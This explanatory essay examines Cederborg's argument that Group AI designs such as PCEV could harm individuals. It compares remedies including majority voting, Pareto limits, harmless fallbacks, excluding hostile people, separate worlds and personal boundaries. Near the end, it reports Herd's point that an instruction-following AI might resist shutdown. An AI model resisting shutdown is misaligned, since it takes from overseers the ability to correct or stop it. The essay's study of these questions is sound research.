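According to Cederborg, billions of people have no common position until someone has chosen a way to resolve their disagreements, and they also disagree about which way to choose. In an invented example of this difficulty, a hundred people have to decide what to do with an empty planet. Forty rank wilderness first, then farmland, then a city. Another 35 rank the city first, then farmland, then wilderness. The remaining 25 rank farmland first, then the city, then wilderness.

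| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| The option with the most first choices wins | Wilderness, with 40 |
| The option with the fewest first choices drops out, and people vote between the other two | City, by 60 to 40 |
| The option that beats each of the others one-on-one wins | Farmland, by 60 to 40 over wilderness and 65 to 35 over the city |

All three rules are reasonable, but each produces a different winner. Letting the people vote on the rules doesn't help. If they care only about the result, they will rank the rules exactly as they rank the winners, so whichever rule they use for this vote will win.

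Wishes about autonomy have the same problem. Suppose most people want everyone to have the final say about themselves, while a minority of fanatics want this only for believers. Under majority rule, everyone would get autonomy. In PCEV, the fanatics could bargain over the choice of rule as they do over everything else, and the heretics might give up some of their autonomy to escape a small chance of hell. So whether people's respect for autonomy protects anyone depends on the initial rule for combining their wishes, which the designers have to choose.

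Cederborg contrasts this with extrapolating a single person, who can object if she dislikes the result of her own extrapolation. If the AI does no extrapolation, the result is simply the person as she is now. A group, however, has no mind that could want anything until some procedure combines its members' wishes. The only mind that could object to that procedure on the group's behalf is the one the procedure creates.

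A commenter on the post was more sceptical, arguing that resolving disagreements about values requires value judgements. On this view, a designer who claims to follow society ends up following his own idea of what is good, and "the nominal society is just a society of you". This overstates the designer's influence. In the example of the planet, the choice of rule decides the winner, but the people's wishes still affect the result under any of the three rules. If all 100 wanted farmland, each rule would choose it.

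### Gregg and his cells

Cederborg also thinks people trust Group AIs because they assume that whatever is good for a group must be good for its members. He compares this to assuming that whatever is good for a person must be good for his cells. His example is a man called Gregg, who wants to upload his mind to a computer and would prefer that none of his cells stay alive afterwards. An AI that did what Gregg wanted would kill every cell in his body, and nobody would conclude that it had misunderstood him.

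A man called Bruce, however, is sure that a better extrapolation of Gregg would spare the cells. Bruce has confused the design problem of doing what Gregg wants with that of keeping cells alive. Cederborg thinks that expecting a correctly implemented CEV to be good for individuals is the same kind of mistake. Gregg's interests often coincide with those of his cells, as when he puts on a seat belt, but groups and individuals are as different from each other as people and cells.

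The comparison shows that a terrible result for individuals doesn't necessarily mean CEV was badly implemented. PCEV could give the heretics a horrific lesser punishment even if every delegate did her job perfectly. So Steve has no reason to feel safe just because an AI correctly carries out its definition of what a group wants.

But a Group AI works out what the group wants from its members' wishes, whereas Gregg's cells have no wishes from which to work out what he wants. Most people want good things for themselves and their families, and under any rule that follows the unanimity principle, the group can't choose an outcome if everyone prefers another available one. This protects Steve only weakly, because a single person who disagrees is enough to remove the protection, but it makes the group more likely to want something tolerable for him. So the analogy shows that a Group AI might be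 bad for its members, but they still have some reason to expect it to be good for them.

### Designs and the word "group"

Cederborg's second premise is that, on any reasonable definition, the group wants Dave changed. Whether he has found a limit on what anyone can build depends on this premise, which seems right in ordinary speech. We might say that the whole office wants Dave to stop but that he is entitled to go on, and we would then be treating his entitlement as separate from what the office wants.

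Social choice theorists use the words differently. They treat Sen's personal rights as one possible feature of the rule that turns individual preferences into the group's choice. Under such a rule, Dave decides what happens to his knuckles, so the group's choice is to leave him alone. If Cederborg is right that a group has no will before someone chooses a rule, he can't easily exclude this one. He can stipulate that everyone in the example uses "the will of the group" in his sense, but that only establishes how they use the phrase.

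The claim that no Group AI can have SPADI depends partly on the meaning of "group". In MPCEV, delegates for billions of people still negotiate and vote on what the AI does, but the restriction rule excludes some of those people's wishes. Cederborg doesn't count such a design as a Group AI. Someone else might describe it as doing what humanity wants within limits, but would expect the same behavior from it as he does.

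By the standard of premise 5, MPCEV may not always have SPADI either. If everyone else thinks Dave would be better off calmer, the wellbeing clause may let the AI change him against his will.

Suppose everyone except one man wants the AI to clear the debris orbiting the Earth. He likes to watch it burn up in the atmosphere, and everyone feels equally strongly. The pattern of wishes is the same as in Dave's case, so a rule based only on how many people want something and how strongly must either clear the debris and change Dave, or do neither. To clear the debris without changing Dave, the rule must also distinguish wishes by what they are about. Whatever the label, any design that protects individuals without letting one objector block everything needs some way to do this, such as the restriction rule or a list of personal rights.

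Sen's book example could give Cederborg a stronger argument than Dave's case does. Critics can deny that a group wants something when one member objects, but they would find it much harder to deny that the group wants what every member prefers. Prude and Lewd both prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, yet if each has firm authority over his own reading, Lewd reads it. The conflict disappears if they can trade that authority away. So if people couldn't trade their say, SPADI would conflict even with unanimous wishes, and they would also lose the most from it then.

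If a group has no will until a rule defines it, the restriction rule has no existing will to distort. Some people might object that a special exception for wishes about Steve interferes with what humanity really wants. Cederborg answers that every possible action, including building no AI, goes against what humanity would want under many other rules. But the designers also can't claim that humanity's will requires the restriction rule, so they would have to justify it to the people who would live under it.

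## Other ways to protect individuals, and which of them people could accept

People who would have to live under the restriction rule may ask whether something simpler would protect them just as well. Take Steve, who smokes and whom some people consider a heretic. He has reason to fear three groups:

- A hostile minority: 1% of people want him in hell.
- A hostile majority: a united 51% would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt everyone else, including Steve.
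- A benevolent majority: everyone else wants him to stop smoking for his own good.

The table assumes that the AI extrapolates everyone correctly and follows its design exactly.

| Design | Is Steve safe from the hostile minority? | From the hostile majority? | From the benevolent majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCEV | No | Perhaps, at a high price | No |
| PCEV with the restriction rule | Yes | Yes | No |
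| Majority vote | Usually | No | No |
| Only changes that make nobody worse off | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the AI may be unable to do anything |
| Bargaining from a harmless fallback | Yes | Yes | Only if the fallback lets him smoke |
| Leaving out hostile people | If the screening catches nearly all of them | If the screening catches them | No |
| A right to die | Only from what is worse than death | Only from what is worse than death | No |
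| A separate world for each person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protected boundaries | From intrusion | From intrusion | From intrusion |

### Majority votes

A majority vote takes away most of the fanatics' bargaining power, because 1% of the ballots can no longer win. But a united 51% could then do anything to the rest. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* adds that letting the AI choose lotteries between outcomes would not help. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant has defined a version of the Condorcet criterion for lotteries, but here the winning lottery always gives the majority its favourite outcome.

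Democracies vote by majority without this happening. A narrow majority that barely cared about persecuting its neighbours would not risk a civil war over it, and the politicians it elected would have limited powers. If a superintelligence carried out the result, the majority could persecute its neighbours at no risk to itself. Cederborg also thinks solid blocs matter more among extrapolated delegates than among ordinary voters, especially if many people value having the same values as the majority.

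A small group can still be dangerous if it holds the deciding votes. Suppose two blocs of 49.5% each want to control the distant galaxies, and the remaining 1% are fanatics. The fanatics could offer their votes to whichever bloc lets the AI punish the other. The two blocs could agree to refuse the fanatics' votes, but each would then be tempted by a better offer from them.

PCEV's imagined lottery makes the 51% less dangerous. Cederborg thinks a majority that barely cared would back down at once, because it could no longer be certain of winning. It would lose little by doing so. But the other 49% would face an even worse draw than the one that makes ordinary people give in to a few fanatics, and they would give up nearly everything to avoid it. The majority could therefore demand large concessions in return for giving up something it hardly wants.

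The designers could require a larger majority instead. If 90% had to agree, any group of more than 10% could protect itself, but Steve would need a veto to protect himself against everyone else.

### Changes that make nobody worse off

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, judged by each person's own preferences. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, suggested limiting the winner of PCEV's imagined draw to Pareto improvements on a world without a superintelligence. A fanatic who won could not choose hell for the heretics, because that would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

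Cederborg replies that no Pareto improvements exist among billions of people. Suppose a believer thinks any powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no AI than let one that neglects this duty decide the world's fate. If the AI punishes a heretic, she is worse off than without it, and if it doesn't, the believer is. These two people are enough to rule out every use of the AI, however much good it would do for everyone else.

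A commenter on Cederborg's post doubted that such a believer would exist after extrapolation. The believer might learn that his religion was false, or realise that he already tolerates many unpunished heretics and trades with them. The commenter put the chance that people like this believer would leave no Pareto improvements at about 20%. The delegates might also find a way around the believer, for example by building an AI that cannot punish anyone. Cederborg answered that the believer would see this as just another way of letting heretics go unpunished.

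The number of people involved favours Cederborg. If each person independently had a one in a billion chance of being such a believer after extrapolation, a population of 8 billion would contain about eight of them on average, and the chance of none would be about 0.03%. At one in 100 billion, the chance of none would be about 92%. The commenter's hope is more plausible if the chances are not independent because extrapolation removes these views from everyone for the same reason.

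The objectors needn't be hostile, either. In another of Cederborg's examples, someone in ancient Egypt demolished a temple and used the stones for a newer one, which later fell too. Two men living today each believe that anyone who can rebuild the right temple from those stones must do so, but they disagree about which temple that is. Each would rather have no AI in charge than one that built the wrong temple. Hardly anyone else minds which temple the AI builds, but it can't satisfy both men.

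The restriction rule would not remove this conflict, because neither wish is about a person. But the two men would cause little trouble in PCEV. Neither wants anything that other people fear, so their delegates would have little to bargain with. The men are a problem only because the Pareto requirement gives everyone a veto.

Cederborg's most extreme case starts from a world in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they were on fire. Two fanatics have incompatible religions, and between them they regard every possible mind as a heretic. Relieving anyone's pain would displease one of the fanatics, so no change could improve even this world without making someone worse off.

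### A fallback in which nobody is harmed

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when somebody uses it. Suppose the delegates must all consent to a deal, and if they can't agree, the AI gives everyone an equal share of the future's resources and stops people from hurting each other. If this fallback is worth 0.8 to an ordinary person, with heaven worth 1, her delegate will refuse any deal worth less than 0.8 to her. How bad hell is makes no difference, because the delegates know that failing to agree won't lead to it.

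Cederborg's arguments against the other two repairs don't refute this one. He objects that without the imagined lottery a majority could do whatever it liked, but under this one the majority needs Steve's consent. He also objects that there may be no Pareto improvements, but if so, everyone gets the fallback.

The commenter proposed a somewhat similar baseline, in which the AI already exists but does nothing. Doing nothing is then always permitted, because it can't be worse than the baseline. Cederborg replied that someone would still object to anything else the AI did. A believer might not think an idle AI was in charge of anything, and so might object only once it acted. Such objections would be a serious problem if the fallback were an idle AI, but a much smaller one if it were a good life for everyone.

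A spiteful person would still gain from his spite, though. The commenter gave an example in which ten people have one cake each and can make 20 more. Nine of them just want cake. The tenth also wants cake, but he dislikes each cake the others get as much as he enjoys one of his own. He will refuse any deal that gives him fewer of the new cakes than the other nine get together. In the commenter's solution, he gets 11 of the new cakes and the others get one each, whereas an equal split would have given everyone two.

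Cederborg expects that people who can only just be bribed would dominate such negotiations, and that they would mainly ask for control over how others live rather than for resources. This seems a fair worry about who gets the gains from a deal. But the nine can always refuse and keep the cake they have, whereas in PCEV ordinary people might give up everything to avoid hell.

A harmless fallback would work well with the restriction rule. The rule would delete the tenth person's dislike of other people's cake, and with it his reason to hold out for 11. The fallback would stop the fanatic who wants temples everywhere and doesn't care whom she hurts to build them. The restriction rule alone would leave her some bargaining power, because a random draw could put her in charge.

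The designers would still have to decide what counts as harm. If the fallback lets Steve smoke, the people who want him to stop have to persuade him or offer him something. If it treats smoking as a harm to prevent, he has to compensate 8 billion people, which he can't afford. The designers would also have to decide whether blasphemy harms a believer and whether a strict upbringing harms a child. A harmless fallback needs a bill of rights, which Yudkowsky didn't trust himself to write.

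Designers could avoid writing it by making the fallback a world in which nobody builds the AI. But another project might then build one that kills everyone. If the delegates expected this, they would accept almost any deal that was even slightly better than extinction.

### Leaving out hostile people

Another approach is to leave hostile people out of the calculation. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a LessWrong essay, proposes extrapolating only a small group of distinguished people, such as Nobel Prize winners. It argues that they would be more likely than humanity as a whole to agree on something decent, and that a few brains would be easier to scan than 7 billion.

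Yudkowsky had already rejected a similar idea because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He thinks that if programmers choose who counts as wise and kind, they are taking over the world by proxy. In response, the essay argues that disenfranchisement matters very little compared with the joy and suffering at stake. One commenter saw no reason to think great scientists are especially moral, and pointed out that CEV is already based on what people would want if they were smarter. Another suggested taking volunteers and screening out sociopaths.

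A small group isn't necessarily safer. If 1% of people are fanatics and 200 members are chosen at random, the chance of including at least one fanatic is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. One fanatic among 200 could leave the other members with nothing in PCEV if hell were more than 199 times as bad as heaven is good. Good screening would reduce this risk, but people outside the group, almost certainly including Steve, would have no delegates.

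Arbital describes a more limited exclusion that starts with everyone:

1. The AI extrapolates all living humans and works out what they would jointly choose.
2. It also extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, and they vote on whether this result is too horrible to allow.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power.
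4. The contributors vote again. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down safely.

Arbital defends the exclusion as poetic justice. If it is all right to act without regard for others, a person who would do so can't complain when others act without regard for him.

This would exclude fanatics who want heretics in hell. It would also exclude the temple builder, whom the restriction rule leaves in the negotiation with most of her wishes intact. But someone who wants to purify heretics through suffering might stay in because he cares about their welfare. Everyone who wants Steve to stop smoking would also stay in.

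Leaving out a whole person would also remove his harmless wishes. Under the restriction rule, a fanatic's delegate can still bargain for a house, a garden or a temple. Without a delegate, the fanatic would depend on other people's goodwill for these. Arbital mentions removing parts of a person's extrapolated decision-making, which might spare the harmless wishes, but the AI would then have to divide up his preferences, much as it does under the restriction rule.

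The contributors' vote might save Steve from hell even if the screening missed somebody. Arbital also considers letting one volunteer look at the result and answer only 1 (proceed) or 0 (stop). She might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she answers 0, so that nobody could use what she had seen to change the result in their own favour.

Cederborg objects that such checks can fail, and that designers can add them to any goal, good or bad. He also discusses letting an extrapolated person choose the rule for combining wishes. Intelligence and good intentions would not ensure that she chose a safe rule, because no single rule correctly describes what humanity wants, and she might well pick PCEV.

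### Dying, or being forgotten

A reader of Cederborg's first post suggested two protections that don't depend on any vote. One is deletion from other people's minds. The other, which includes a right to die, is a ban on outcomes that someone doesn't consent to.

If everyone forgot Steve, that would help protect him from Fred, who hates him personally, but not from people who want every heretic punished or every smoker to stop, and his mother would forget him too.

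The right to die could protect Steve more. If nobody could take it away, even a fanatic who won the imagined draw could do little worse to him than make him prefer death. If death is worth 0 to him, the draw is worth about 0.99, the same as when the AI deletes the fanatics' wish, so ordinary delegates would no longer have reason to give away the future.

A hostile AI could still get around the right by threatening people Steve loves, so that he would want to stay. Cederborg also points out that the AI could carry out his lesser punishment even if the original heretics were gone. The right would cover any new minds the AI created, but the AI could design them never to ask to leave.

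Even if it worked perfectly, the right to die would protect Steve only from what he considers worse than death. A majority could take away his home, his friends and his cigarettes, as long as he still preferred to live. A right to move somewhere else would protect him better, but then the AI would need to keep a place for him that other people couldn't control.

### A separate world for each person

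The ELYSIUM proposal would give everyone a separate world arranged according to their own wishes. Fanatics could fill theirs with temples. Steve could smoke in his, and neither a majority nor a minority would decide how he lived.

This resembles running a separate CEV for each person. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* reports that Yudkowsky accepted this might be a reasonable final arrangement but didn't want to start with it. CEV is supposed to let people replace the original procedure with a better one, but if everybody has a separate CEV, nobody can change the general procedure without overriding someone's CEV.

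Separate worlds also can't give people much of what they want from each other. Edwin would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge, but from his own world he can't stop her from marrying the judge in hers. People could still meet if they both agreed to. But someone who wanted to live in a city with millions of real strangers would have to find enough people willing to live with her, or settle for artificial people.

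Those artificial people would need protection too. If 1% of 8 billion people were fanatics, 80 million fanatics would each have a world in which they might create heretics to torture. The designers could forbid this, but they would then have to decide how people may treat the minds they create. A vegan couldn't protect animals in other people's worlds without a common rule. Someone would also have to decide whose world a baby grows up in.

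### Boundaries around persons

People could go on sharing a world if the AI respected a boundary around each of them. The researcher Andrew Critch has developed this idea for living things in general, which separate themselves from their surroundings with barriers such as cell walls, skin and fences. A person's boundary might enclose her body, her mind and perhaps her home. The AI would not cross it without her permission, no matter how many people wanted it to.

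Critch also suggested that respect for boundaries could be the fallback when negotiations fail. He thought people might count as having agreed to this without discussing it, because each could work out what the others would accept. Cederborg objected that some people would never accept it. His two fanatics, who between them regard everyone as a heretic, would reject any fallback that left heretics unpunished.

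This is a good objection to the claim that everyone has tacitly agreed, but boundaries might still protect people who never agreed to them, because a boundary can work without the approval of the people it restrains.

Cederborg's point about "membranes" applies here too. Unless the boundary also covers how the AI adopts preferences about Steve, an AI that wanted to hurt him could do so without crossing it, for example by buying the farms that feed him or persuading his friends to leave him. A boundary that did cover this would have much the same effect as the restriction rule.

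The designers would also have to decide where each boundary runs. When Steve smokes on his balcony, the smoke drifts into his neighbour's bedroom. The AI would have to either interfere with him in his own home or let him intrude on hers.

### Can people with different values accept the rule?

Protecting Steve is only one purpose of CEV. Arbital describes it as a goal that people can agree on even though they disagree about what is good. In its example, one honest scientist thinks the mass of an electron is 9.1 × 10^−28 grams and another thinks it is 9.1 × 10^−34 grams. Neither wants to program an AI with the other's figure, and both would dislike a compromise of 9.1 × 10^−31 grams. But they might agree to let a superintelligence work out the answer from the evidence.

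Likewise, before they know the result, people might agree to let an AI extrapolate everyone's wishes. Nobody could then easily persuade the others to extrapolate her wishes alone.

A built-in restriction makes this agreement harder because it treats each person as the proper judge of wishes about her, which is a disputed moral view. Many people think parents, elders or God have authority over how a person lives, and some of them think this authority doesn't depend on her approval.

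Suppose nobody in a small religious town works on the holy day. The residents value the silence, which they can have only if everyone takes part, but the baker wants to work. Under the restriction rule, the AI counts the others' wish that he rest only if he approves of it or they want it for his own good. If he works, he attacks nobody, but the town loses the silence.

Arbital's argument from poetic justice doesn't work against these people, because they are willing to live under the same power they want over others. The baker's neighbours rest on the holy day too, and most of them would accept the elders' authority even when it went against their own wishes.

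The best reply is that every way of combining wishes favours some people over others. Majority voting favours large, united groups. PCEV favours people who want to do serious harm, and adding up wishes after scaling them to equal variance favours people who care about only one outcome.

The choice of whose wishes to count is also open to dispute. The reader of Arbital's entry who questioned drawing only on the living also mentioned weighting people by their present influence, which would favor the rich. He added that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. He thought that if the aim is to avoid a fight over AI, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect.

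This reply shows that the designers can't avoid taking a side, but people might still find some sides much easier to accept than others. One advantage of the restriction rule is that it allows a communal life among people who want one. A resident can approve of her elders' wishes about her, including wishes she dislikes, as long as she wants their authority to count. The town loses its authority over those who refuse it, such as the baker.

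Second, the town is a tiny minority, so its people would lose any vote if everyone outside wanted them to give up their religion. The approval clause would protect them from outsiders who simply found the religion annoying. Members of a faith with two billion followers have less reason to value this protection, since they might expect to do well in a vote.

The wellbeing clause makes the bargain less clear for the town. If concern for someone's soul counts as concern for his wellbeing, the elders' wish that the baker rest may count after all. But the wishes of billions of outsiders who think the elders would be happier without their religion may count too. Requiring a person's approval for every wish about them would protect both the baker and the elders, but it would favour individual autonomy even more strongly.

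### Would anyone build an AI like this?

The choice between these designs matters in practice only if somebody might build a Sovereign AI that draws on everyone's wishes. In the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd argued that the first developers of very capable AI will instead aim for an AI that follows instructions. He thinks this is easier than building one that shares humanity's values, and that developers would rather have an AI that serves their own goals than everyone's.

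Cederborg replied that an instruction-following AI could be the limited first system that CEV's own supporters plan to build before a Sovereign AI. The people controlling it would then have to choose a design for the second AI, perhaps in a hurry.

He gives the example of a limited AI that acts only on resolutions of the UN Security Council. The Council's five permanent members agree on a design for a Sovereign AI but would like more time to look for hidden flaws. If a new political movement took over one of the five countries, it could veto the launch, perhaps permanently. The governments in power might therefore launch the AI before they finished checking the design.

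Users could ask the limited AI to find out what humanity wants, but it couldn't answer until someone gave it a rule for resolving disagreements. It might still help people compare possible rules. However, Cederborg warns that this help would depend on definitions of ideas like "explanation", which might work well for other tasks but fail for this one. The AI could then convince its users to adopt a terrible design without detecting that anything was wrong.

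Herd agreed with nearly all of this. He didn't think it was safe to assume that such an AI could work out the right goal for a more powerful one, and he also worried about a vicious person gaining control and keeping it forever. But he thought researchers should first study the goals that developers are pursuing now. For example, if an AI's first priority is to follow new instructions, it may resist being shut down, because it couldn't receive instructions afterwards.

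Their remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. Cederborg said in 2025 that nobody was working full-time on finding flaws in goals for a Sovereign AI, and that even a limited effort could prevent some terrible outcomes. He doesn't claim to know how long this work would take or how much time people will have for it. Herd's priorities make more sense if an AI that follows instructions would leave people plenty of time for it, and Cederborg's make more sense if it would not.

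Steve would have reason to worry about the limited AI too. It would have no delegate for him, and whoever instructed it could decide what it did to him without asking for his approval.
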